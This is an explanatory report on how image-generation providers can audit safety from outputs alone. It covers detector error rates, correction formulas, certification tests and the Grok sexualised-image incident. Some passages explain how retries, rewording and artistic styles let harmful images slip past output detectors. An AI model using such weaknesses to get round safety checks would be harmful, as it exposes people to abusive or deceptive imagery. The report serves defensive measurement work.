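# Auditing image generators from the outside: what a provider can verify without access to the model

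## The image service, its detector and what the provider can see

A text-to-image service takes a written request, called a prompt, and uses a machine-learning model to generate one or more pictures to match it. Many companies that offer such a service did not build the model and cannot look inside it. They are still responsible for what the service shows people, which can include sexual images of real individuals, gore and extremist propaganda. They can see the prompts, the finished images and the results from a *detector*, a separate program that labels or scores an image, usually as safe or unsafe. Auditing from the outside means supporting safety claims about the service with that evidence alone.

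In this report, the *provider* offers the image service and is responsible for its safety, but has no access to the model's internals. The *model supplier* holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does, and either runs the model or licenses it. Some papers call this company the provider. An *auditor* is anyone, inside or outside the provider, who tests a claim about the service.

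### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks for a photo of two senators in a fistfight. A prompt filter first checks the text and any picture the user has uploaded for editing. If the filter flags the request, the service refuses it. Otherwise the generator makes an image and the detector examines it. The service then releases the image or returns a refusal.

Commercial services often repeat some of these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes one such service. A language model first checks the request against policy. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind prompts, then checks all text and images going into the generator, and the finished image before the user sees it. *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of safety in image models by Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), lists the prompt filter and the output checker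 as two widely used controls that require no change to the model's parameters. A provider without the weights can therefore put its own filter in front of the generator and its own detector behind it.

OpenAI also wrote prompts to elicit images that break its rules, ran them through the whole system and measured the outcomes. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a harmful image that the safeguards would have let through. For sexual content, the corresponding figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. The harmful share is low in both cases, but for sexual content this depends almost entirely on blocking. The blocked shares don't show how often the generator itself drew something harmful, because a prompt blocked at the input produces no image to judge. OpenAI cautions that the figures apply only to a fixed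 set of adversarial prompts and the configurations it tested, and do not represent production traffic.

### Why one prompt gives many images

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe generation as the reverse path, which refines coarse structure into fine detail. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the procedure step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numbers, c. The program then draws a starting image of pure random noise, which is about 3.1 million numbers for a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At each step the network predicts the noise from the current image, the step number and c, and the program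 uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image. The final image is a random draw from p(x | c), the distribution of images x that the model associates with the prompt c.

A fresh draw of noise therefore gives a different picture for the same words. One test of a prompt shows the result of only one draw, so a prompt that gave a harmless image the first time may give a harmful one the next. Services make use of this variety. For example, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, the documentation for its Imagen models, lists four images per prompt as the default. Some models are designed differently. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, the company's earlier GPT Image models first produce specialised image tokens, small units from which the system renders the picture.

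### Three ways to be outside the model

The most common provider is probably a company that calls another company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It can log every prompt its users send, the settings, the images it receives and the scores its own detector gives them. It learns much less about what the supplier withheld. When OpenAI blocks a request, the error can include the stage (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and a broad category such as harassment or violence. The caller can also log a request ID, but OpenAI does not expose its internal classifier labels or scores. The caller never receives the blocked image, so it cannot check whether the block was right.

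Google Cloud returns distinct codes for a filtered prompt and a filtered image, with a category for each. When the model itself declines, however, the caller usually gets a text reply that it cannot make unsafe images, with the ordinary finish reason "STOP". A provider that counts only filter codes will miss those refusals. For Imagen, Google Cloud also lets callers choose how strictly the filter blocks and request rounded safety scores, which are off by default, for content that passed.

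A platform that runs models built by others may hold a model without being able to see its conversations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, receives models from their developers for its Bedrock service and runs them in accounts that the developers cannot enter. Whether AWS's safety staff may examine the weights presumably depends on the contract. Its staff may not see the traffic either. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a policy of "zero operator access" with exceptions for particular models. For example, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's language models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and for most OpenAI models it keeps the traffic that a classifier has flagged. The full record of requests and responses belongs to the customer, who must switch logging on and does not hold the model. AWS states that neither it nor the model developers can see that log.

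In the third arrangement, a safety team, in-house or hired, tests the model from the outside under the supplier's supervision. What it can log depends on the access the supplier grants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the option of switching off the safety classifiers as part of black-box access. A team with that option can record images that the service would normally withhold from an ordinary API caller. Time is often short. External evaluators of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access in practice is often limited to a black-box API and remains at the developer's discretion.

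### Levels of access

Much of this literature uses the vocabulary of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as activations (the values that artificial neurons take while the model runs) or the probabilities from which the model samples. For diffusion models, Wei and colleagues place the half-finished images at each denoising step in this category. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result), and allows them to fine-tune the model by training it further.

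Casper and colleagues introduce the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about a model's development and deployment, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the findings of the developer's own tests. An auditor could have this information without the model's weights, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the model's parameters.

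Some definitions of grey-box access would include a provider with good logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats a firm that deploys someone else's model as the standard example of grey-box access, because the firm holds the logs, the prompts and the configuration. It reserves "black-box" for an outsider such as a regulator. Charnock and colleagues count a view of the safety classifiers' responses as grey-box too. But those logs and scores describe the service around the model and reveal nothing about the model's own workings, so it seems better to keep the narrower sense, in which black-box access is the ability to send prompts and see outputs, and nothing else of the model.

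### Are black-box audits enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, where an auditor can only query a system and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. They tend to miss unusual failures such as jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get around safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example by testing an output filter apart from the generator behind it. Results depend on how the auditor chose the queries, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues add that explanations drawn from outputs alone are often unreliable, and that black-box findings give little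 guidance on repair.

White-box access would help with several of these problems. An auditor with gradients can compute which change to an input pushes the model hardest towards failure, while a black-box auditor must search by trial and error or borrow an attack from an open model and hope that it transfers. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. But Casper and colleagues describe the methods for reading a model's internals as imperfect, and thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

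Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, responded within weeks in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She argued that none of the five limitations was a valid objection to her work. She wrote that her audits do not depend on guesses about relevant inputs because they use all the historical data she can obtain on how a system treated actual people. She agreed that black-box access hides which component failed and offers little help with fixing it. She thought neither point mattered, because an audit decides whether something is going wrong, and an auditor who is also paid to repair the system has a conflict of interest. She also argued that an auditor need not care about hidden flaws in a system's reasoning as long as it consistently passes a well-designed battery of discrimination tests. She called explanations of algorithms "almost always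 nonsense".

Much of this dispute is about what an audit is for. O'Neil's method can directly test claims that a deployed system has treated some group badly or that it produced a certain share of bad outcomes last year, and gradients add little to those tests. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can show that failures exist. The two sides disagree about how to test claims that no input produces a given kind of harm, that the model lacks an ability, or that a repair fixed the root cause of a problem. Historical records cannot settle these claims because they contain only what people have already tried.

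An image provider needs claims of both sorts, and O'Neil's answer fits its position less well than it fits hers. Before launch there is no history of real use, so the provider has to invent or borrow prompts, and it depends on rules of thumb to do so, as Casper and colleagues describe. After launch there is a history, but it consists of pictures, and a person or a program must still judge which are harmful. That is harder than reading a record of who received a loan or a job offer. For ordinary use of a running service, though, O'Neil seems right that a careful study of outputs can support a useful conclusion.

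### Five assumptions behind any claim from outputs

Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries to a black-box system cannot guarantee anything about it "without additional assumptions". For an image service, there are five such assumptions.

1. The detector recognises the harm. A count of harmful images is in practice a count of images that a detector or a human reviewer labelled harmful, and the two counts differ whenever the labels are wrong.
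2. The test prompts resemble real use. The *failure rate* is the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution yields a harmful image, so a rate measured on one distribution applies to users only if their prompts are similar.
3. The model's behaviour does not hinge on inputs that the tests miss. A model may respond to a *trigger*, an input feature that switches it to different behaviour and is rare or absent in tests.
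4. Users do not search for failures. A rate measured on randomly drawn prompts describes how often harm turns up by chance, whereas a determined user rewords a refused request until something gets through.
5. The system tested is the system served. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn of silent updates by the company that runs the model, and a changed setting can matter as well: in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), almost all measures of unsafe content rose when standard image models ran with only 16 denoising steps.

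## How far a detector's verdict on an image can be trusted

The first of those five assumptions, that the detector recognises the harm, is hard to check because people use the word "unsafe" for three different things. An image can harm someone by humiliating, deceiving or injuring them. It can break the provider's written policy. Or a detector can label it unsafe, which means only that a program returned a certain output for its pixels. The three often coincide, but the label is the only one a provider can observe at scale.

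### Harm, breach and label

A detector can label an image correctly even when the image is harmless and the policy allows it. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that applies whatever written policy its operator supplies. One of the paper's two test sets has categories such as "Woman Breast", "Alcohol" and "ID Card", which describe what a picture contains. If a user asks for a realistic picture of a bare breast for a leaflet on self-examination, a detector may correctly flag it as "Woman Breast", though the picture harms nobody and a sensible policy would allow it. A careful reviewer could usually tell from the picture whether it breaches the policy, because the clinical setting is visible.

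The photo of two senators in a fistfight is harder. A reviewer who recognises the senators can apply a rule against realistic violent images of living politicians. Whether the picture deceives anyone depends on the caption, where people post it and whether the fight took place. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave several detectors a policy that warns against guessing about such things: "Do not invent intent, provenance, authenticity, or missing facts." The provider does know that its own generator made the picture, a relevant fact that the pixels may not show.

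An intimate image of a real person may be harmless or a serious abuse depending on whether that person consented, which no detector can determine from the image alone. A provider can avoid this problem by banning all sexual images of identifiable real people, with or without consent. Reviewers can then judge a breach without knowing about consent, although they must still recognise that the person is real. Because the count of breaches can then include consensual images, it does not measure how many people were harmed.

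In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on the platform X. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok had posted in one week and another to decide whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of them as sexualised, about 65%. CCDH applied that share to roughly 4.6 million images and estimated a total of 3,002,712.

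That total counts images labelled as sexualized. The AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), described all of the roughly 3 million images as non-consensual. But CCDH had cautioned that it did not analyse the original photos or prompts, or determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted. A large share may well have been non-consensual, but its size can't be determined from the sample.

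Some companies are trying to measure harm more directly. OpenAI reports that it has moved its image evaluations from matching outputs against a taxonomy towards an "outcome-based" assessment of real harmful-output risk. This seems like the right direction, but it makes labelling harder because reviewers must judge an image's likely effects as well as its content.

### How detectors compare with human reviewers

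A provider measures a detector's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which nearly always come from human reviewers applying a policy. From here on, a "harmful" image is one that such reviewers would label harmful. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of harmful images that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. *Specificity* is the share of harmless images that the detector passes, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity.

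Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed a detector to label 82,880 images from seven generators, so they first tested three candidates. Two annotators independently labelled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.786, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After the annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, the researchers compared each detector's labels with the agreed ones. The safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion matched the human labels on 59.0% of images, a classifier from earlier academic work called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

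The ranking is useful, but an agreement rate combines missed harmful images and false alarms into one number. If 10% of the images in a sample are harmful, a detector that labels every image safe matches human judgments 90% of the time but misses every harmful image. To estimate how much harm its service produces, a provider needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity separately.

The choice of detector also affected how the generators compared. Leng and colleagues used the Moderation API to score images from one set of long, detailed prompts. The two diffusion models had average unsafe scores of 0.280 and 0.200, lower than all five of the newer multimodal models tested. When the scoring was repeated with Unsafe Diffusion, the diffusion models' scores rose to 0.383 and 0.337, and one of the newer models, Janus, scored lower than both at 0.313. Leng and colleagues point out that the overall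 trend held, but a provider choosing between Janus and a diffusion model would have reached opposite conclusions about which was safer, depending on the detector.

Even a correct "safe" label can mislead. On a sample of crude prompts from the message board 4chan, one diffusion model produced garbled or meaningless images 80.0% of the time. The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of these garbled images from unsafe prompts as safe. The images were harmless, but only because the model had failed to interpret the prompts.

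*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of unsafe content. Its three annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47. When people disagree this much about what is unsafe, part of a detector's measured error comes from disagreement among the annotators.

Several of the detectors covered only a small part of the problem. The widely used NudeNet detects sexual content, while Q16, another popular choice, covers violence and hate but not sexual images. Within a single category, one detector could miss more harmful images while another wrongly flagged more harmless ones. On hateful images, Q16 missed 30.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. A provider that mainly wants to stop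 hateful images might prefer GPT-4V and accept the complaints, but its false alarms are a serious problem if the provider wants to count hateful images.

Newer detectors probably do better on this kind of content. Xu and colleagues report that SafeVision was 92.0% and 91.3% accurate on their own two test sets.

### Harm that is not visible on the surface

Those tests mostly concern nudity, gore, hateful symbols and other content that a viewer can recognise at once. Zhu and colleagues built FVH-Bench to cover functional visual harm, their term for the risk from what an image enables rather than what it depicts. Images that pose this risk may not look alarming. Examples include a diagram that explains how to bypass a lock, a forged laboratory certificate that lists unsafe water as safe, and a hospital-style leaflet that tells people with serious symptoms to stay at home.

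The benchmark crosses five harmful functions with ten risk domains, ranging from physical violence to financial fraud and sexual exploitation. The functions are enabling an action, fabricating evidence, simulating an interface or conversation, mimicking an authority, and packaging a harmful message persuasively. Zhu and colleagues used four agents built on the language model GPT-5.4 to write the prompts. One agent chose a gap in coverage, another devised a scenario, a third wrote the image request, and the last approved it, discarded it or sent it back, with at most three revisions. Five people then independently checked that each surviving prompt had a clear harmful objective, had the right function and domain labels, and was clear and consistent. A prompt needed approval from at least four of them, and 669 of the 750 candidates remained.

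Zhu and colleagues sent these prompts to 11 image generators. Three multimodal models scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it realised the requested harm and how usable it was for that purpose. On a subset of 300 images, the automated scores closely tracked human ratings, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94.

| Generator | Refused | Harm realised (1–5) | Usability for harm (1–5) |
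|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69% | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.76 | 4.18 |
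| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The average refusal rate was 2.45%. GPT Image 2 refused most often but produced the most usable harmful pictures when it did not refuse, largely because it renders text and layout well. The scores measure apparent support for harm, and Zhu and colleagues caution that they do not measure actual damage or how often real users make such requests.

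The detector results matter more to a provider. Zhu and colleagues randomly sampled 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and added 200 benign ones in the same visual forms, such as ordinary guides, notices and app screens.

| Detector | Input | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Image | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% | 0.0% |
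| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and image | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| General policy, Qwen3-VL | Image | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| General policy, GPT-5.4 | Image | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Condition-Decomposed, Qwen3-VL | Image | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Condition-Decomposed, GPT-5.4 | Image | 90.8% | 0.0% |

The last four rows cover general-purpose models used instead of dedicated detectors. In the "general policy" rows, the model reads a one-page policy and gives a verdict. The Condition-Decomposed method, which Zhu and colleagues designed, checks for each of the five functions whether the relevant content is present, whether it is substantively harmful and whether the visual form contributes to the harm. It also checks for a benign exception, such as a clear "specimen" mark on a document.

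ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful images at almost the same rate as harmless ones, so its labels carried almost no information here. Llama Guard 4's recall nearly tripled when it could also read the prompt, which a provider always has. The gain may shrink in real use, because every FVH-Bench prompt states a clear harmful objective and a careful user would hide one. Some of the low scores may also reflect a mismatch between a detector's policy and the benchmark's. ShieldGemma 2, Shieldstral and the general-policy models all received a policy written to cover the benchmark's ten domains, but a detector that works from its own narrower policy can pass a forged certificate and be correct by that policy.

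The 90.8% is impressive, but the absence of false positives deserves less confidence. Zhu and colleagues generated all 200 benign controls with GPT Image 2 from everyday scenarios, so the set includes few of the awkward cases that arise in a real service, such as a genuine-looking invoice that a user wants for a training course. The method also gives images that it first judged safe up to two further reviews, while a first verdict of "unsafe" is final, so the extra reviews can only add flags, including false ones. The sample is also small. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would still produce no false alarms on 200 harmless images about 13% of the time. For a service where harm is rare, the difference between a rate of zero and 1% can change the conclusion.

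### Correcting a count for detector error

Let p be the true share of harmful images and q the share that the detector flags. Flags come from two sources. The detector flags a fraction of the harmful images equal to its sensitivity, and a fraction of the harmless ones equal to one minus its specificity:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

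and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for disease screening. The denominator is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless images at the same rate. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible. ShieldGemma 2 had a J of about 0.001 on FVH-Bench. An image-only detector would have a J of exactly 0 for identifying non-consensual pictures if they looked the same as consensual ones.

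Suppose a provider runs a detector on 10,000 images and it flags 250, so q is 0.025. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated share of harmful images is 0.005 / 0.88, or about 0.57%. That is roughly 57 images, of which the detector caught 51 and missed 6. The other 199 flags are false alarms. Reporting the raw 2.5% would overstate the share of harmful images more than fourfold, even though the detector is good by the standards of this field.

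The estimate is extremely sensitive to specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated share of harmful images |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.78% |
| 0.99 | 1.69% |
| 0.98 | 0.57% |
| 0.975 | 0% |
| 0.97 | below zero |

At a specificity of 0.975, false alarms alone would account for all 250 flags. At a lower specificity, the estimated share of harmful images would be negative, which is impossible and means that the result is due to chance or that the assumed error rates are wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.60 would raise the estimate at a specificity of 0.98 only to 0.86%. A provider would need thousands of harmless images labeled by humans to tell a specificity of 0.98 from one of 0.975. With 200 images, the standard error is about one percentage point.

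False alarms matter less when harm is common. Correcting CCDH's 65% for the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98 would raise it to about 72%. CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, about 0.5%. A classifier working alone with a false positive rate of one in 200 would flag about that many by mistake. For rare categories, a count is convincing only if people have checked the flagged images.

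A low count of harmful images may mean that the detector missed them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor customer-service-style transactions, examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. Similarly, an image detector that cannot recognise forged certificates will report none, however many the service makes. High sensitivity measured on nudity doesn't show that a detector can recognise forged certificates, so a provider should estimate each kind of harm separately where it can.

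### Why error rates do not carry over to the next generator

A detector's sensitivity and specificity depend on the images it is tested on, although they are often quoted as fixed properties. Qu and colleagues tested detectors using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe). On sexual content, the score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 on real images to 0.727 on AI-generated ones, while that of MultiHeaded, a classifier trained on AI-generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815.

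Qu and colleagues traced some detector errors to artistic styles and to grids of several small pictures, both common in AI output. They took 17 unsafe photographs that detectors had classified correctly and made 153 variations, some in the style of an oil painting and some rearranged as grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid became finer. A generator that tends to produce painterly images could therefore look safer than a photorealistic one because the detector misses more of its unsafe images.

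Leng and colleagues trained a detector to tell AI-generated images from real ones, using fakes from Janus alone. It was nearly perfect on Janus but generalised poorly to other generators. Training on all seven generators brought accuracy above 90% for each, but longer prompts could still reduce it. For images from TokenFlow, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% as the prompts became more detailed. So a change in how users write prompts may be enough to alter a detector's error rates, even if the generator stays the same.

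The correction formula shows how much damage this can do. If a provider uses error rates measured on an old generator, the error in its estimate for the new one is

[p × (true sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (assumed specificity − true specificity)] / assumed J

When harmful images are rare, the estimated rate of harm depends mainly on the detector's specificity, the share of harmless images it correctly passes. Suppose specificity is 0.98 on the old generator and 0.975 on the new one, and both produce harmful images 0.57% of the time. A provider that corrected the new model's results using the old specificity would estimate a rate of about 1.13% and wrongly conclude that the new model was twice as dangerous.

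Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure in a test where one language model marked two others' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.094 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The correction formula with shared error rates made the error larger, putting it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The test used text, but the algebra is not specific to text.

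### What a human-labelled subsample adds

A provider can check the detector by having people label a random sample of its own images, made by the current generator from current prompts. If the provider uses the detector to block images, it should draw the sample before blocking, because afterward only the images the detector did not flag remain.

The provider can use these labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity afresh. It can also skip both and use a method called prediction-powered inference. This starts from the share of harmful images that people found in the subsample, then adjusts it according to whether the detector flagged more or fewer images there than in the full set:

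estimate = human share + λ × (flagged share in full set − flagged share in subsample)

Suppose people find 5 harmful images among 500, or 1%, while the detector flags 3% of those 500 and 2.5% of the full set. The subsample probably contained slightly more harm than the full set, so prediction-powered inference lowers the estimate. It multiplies the 0.5-point difference between the detector's two rates by a weight λ, which depends on how informative the detector is, and subtracts the result from 1%. Fiedler's formula gives a λ of about 0.2 for the worked example above, so the estimate becomes 0.9%. As a detector's J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the human labels alone. The older correction becomes very unstable in the same situation. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference was the only approach that got the direction of the gap right, though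 it overstated the size. Its drawback is that each new generator generally needs a new set of human labels.

When harm is rare, a random subsample is an inefficient way to estimate a detector's sensitivity. At a true rate of 0.57%, 1,000 random images contain about six harmful ones, which is far too few. A provider can label extra examples of known harmful images, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate labels adaptively to shorten the final confidence interval. But the extra examples must still resemble the harm that the service produces. Small calibration sets can also leave a comparison between two systems undecided. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled items for each system, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

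### What a test with an imperfect judge can guarantee

Often a provider doesn't need a precise estimate. It needs to show that the failure rate is below some limit, and to keep the risk of wrongly declaring a bad service safe at, say, 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a procedure for doing this with an imperfect judge. People label a small calibration set, which yields estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. The tester then converts the limit on true failures, α, into a limit on flags:

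α′ = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × α

The judge labels a much larger set of images. The service passes only if the flagged share is below α′ by a safety margin, which grows with the uncertainty in the measured flagged share, sensitivity and false positive rate.

For the image service above, suppose the limit is 1% and the calibration set contains 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless images, with the same error rates as before. Then α′ is 2.88%. At a 5% risk of false certification, the margin is about 0.77 points, so the service passes only if the detector flags less than about 2.1% of images. The detector flagged 2.5%, so the service fails, even though the best estimate of its true failure rate is 0.57%. Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate.

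Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of false certification is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. They call this finite-sample control, but with small samples the extra term could push the actual risk above a chosen level of 5%. They acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small. Their main simulation used a failure limit of 25%, and their experiments used text datasets on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. The guarantee is also relative to the human labels. Feng and colleagues leave tasks where reviewers disagree about safety as an open problem, and these would include UnsafeBench, which has a kappa of 0.47.

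They also derive when using a detector gives a more powerful test than human labels alone. For a fairly safe service with a failure rate of 0.57%, a limit of 1% and calibration images drawn at random from the service, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate fails their condition by a wide margin. Human labels alone give the more powerful test because accurately estimating a 2% false positive rate takes more labels than counting the rare harmful images directly. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3% before the detector helped. The FVH-Bench results cannot establish a rate that low, since a detector with a true rate of 0.3% would flag none of the 200 benign controls only slightly more than half the time, and one with a rate of 0.9% would still flag none about one time in six.

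## What blocking, retrying and rewriting can guarantee

A provider can use a detector to block harmful images as well as to count them. The detector then serves as an *output gate*, which checks each generated image and releases only those that pass. This guarantees that every released image passed the detector at the threshold in use, but not that every released image is harmless, because the gate also releases any harmful image the detector misses.

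### How much harm gets through

Let p be the share of harmful images among those that reach the gate. Missed harmful images make up p × (1 − sensitivity) of the generator's output, and correctly passed harmless ones make up (1 − p) × specificity. The probability that a released image is harmful is therefore

P(harmful | released) = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

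The result is simpler in odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless images:

odds after the gate = odds before the gate × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

If a service has a true harm rate of 0.57% and its detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the gate reduces the share of harmful images about tenfold, to about 0.06%. If the detector flags harmful and harmless images at the same rate, as ShieldGemma 2 nearly did on FVH-Bench, the gate removes images at random and the harmful share stays the same.

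The failure rate per prompt can be much lower than the rate among released images. In OpenAI's tests, the failure rate per prompt was about half as high for sexual content as overall. But because the safeguards blocked most of the sexual prompts, about 4.8% of the images they would have released from the rest were harmful, compared with 1.4% overall.

### Measuring a gate with its own detector

If a provider blocks images with a detector and then runs the same detector over the released images, it will find no failures, because it has already removed every image that the detector flags. The count would be zero whether the detector missed 5% of harmful images or all of them.

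A second detector can reveal some of the first one's misses, but only where their blind spots differ. Human review of released images is better, though expensive when little harm gets through. At the 0.06% rate above, reviewers would find about six harmful images in 10,000, which is another reason to sample before the gate.

### Retrying the same prompt

Suppose a prompt yields a harmful image 30% of the time and the detector misses 5% of harmful images. One attempt then releases a harmful image with probability 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. If attempts are independent, a user who sends the prompt 20 times gets at least one harmful image with probability 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. If the service returns four images per request, the default for Google's Imagen, the probability is 5.9% for a single request. The provider would have to stop after three images to keep it below 5%.

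A provider may prefer to avoid refusals by regenerating automatically until an image passes. With a specificity of 0.98, each attempt releases an image with probability 0.015 + 0.70 × 0.98, or 0.701. The released image is harmful with probability 0.015 / 0.701, about 2.1%. This is higher than the 1.5% for a single attempt because requests that would have been refused are now retried, and some retries release a harmful image.

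The difference is small for this prompt, but it grows quickly as prompts become riskier:

| Harmful images before the gate | Harm released, one attempt | Harm released, regenerating until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31.5% |

With a single attempt, the chance of releasing a harmful image cannot exceed the detector's miss rate of 5%. Automatic regeneration removes that limit, because on a prompt that nearly always produces harmful images, the gate keeps rejecting them until the detector misses one or the generator produces a harmless one.

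These figures assume that the detector's misses are independent, which is unlikely. UnsafeBench traced some misses to artistic styles, and a prompt that asks for an oil painting will produce one on every attempt. Suppose the detector misses every harmful image from 5% of prompts and none from the rest. The average miss rate is still 5%, and a single attempt still releases a harmful image 1.5% of the time. Twenty attempts at a randomly chosen prompt now have only about a 5% chance of releasing at least one, because repetition helps only with the prompts the detector misses. For those prompts, the chance is more than 99.9%, and a user who finds one can reuse or share it. A user who rewords the request after each refusal is trying new prompts, which pushes the chance back towards 26%.

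Prompts also differ in how often they produce harmful images. Suppose 90% of prompts never do and the other 10% do so nine times in ten. With the same detector, only about 0.5% of the images that pass on the first attempt are harmful. If the service regenerates until an image passes, the share rises to about 3.1%, because risky prompts rarely pass at first but each eventually yields a released image. About 83% of the prompts flagged on the first attempt are risky, so refusing after the first flag seems much safer than trying again.

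In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result: a threshold can keep the average risk of individual passing images below a limit without doing so for the images a search procedure releases. Searching changes which prompts receive an image, as in the example above. It can also change which image each prompt receives, for instance when the system picks the candidate its detector rates highest, since the detector may have rated that image wrongly.

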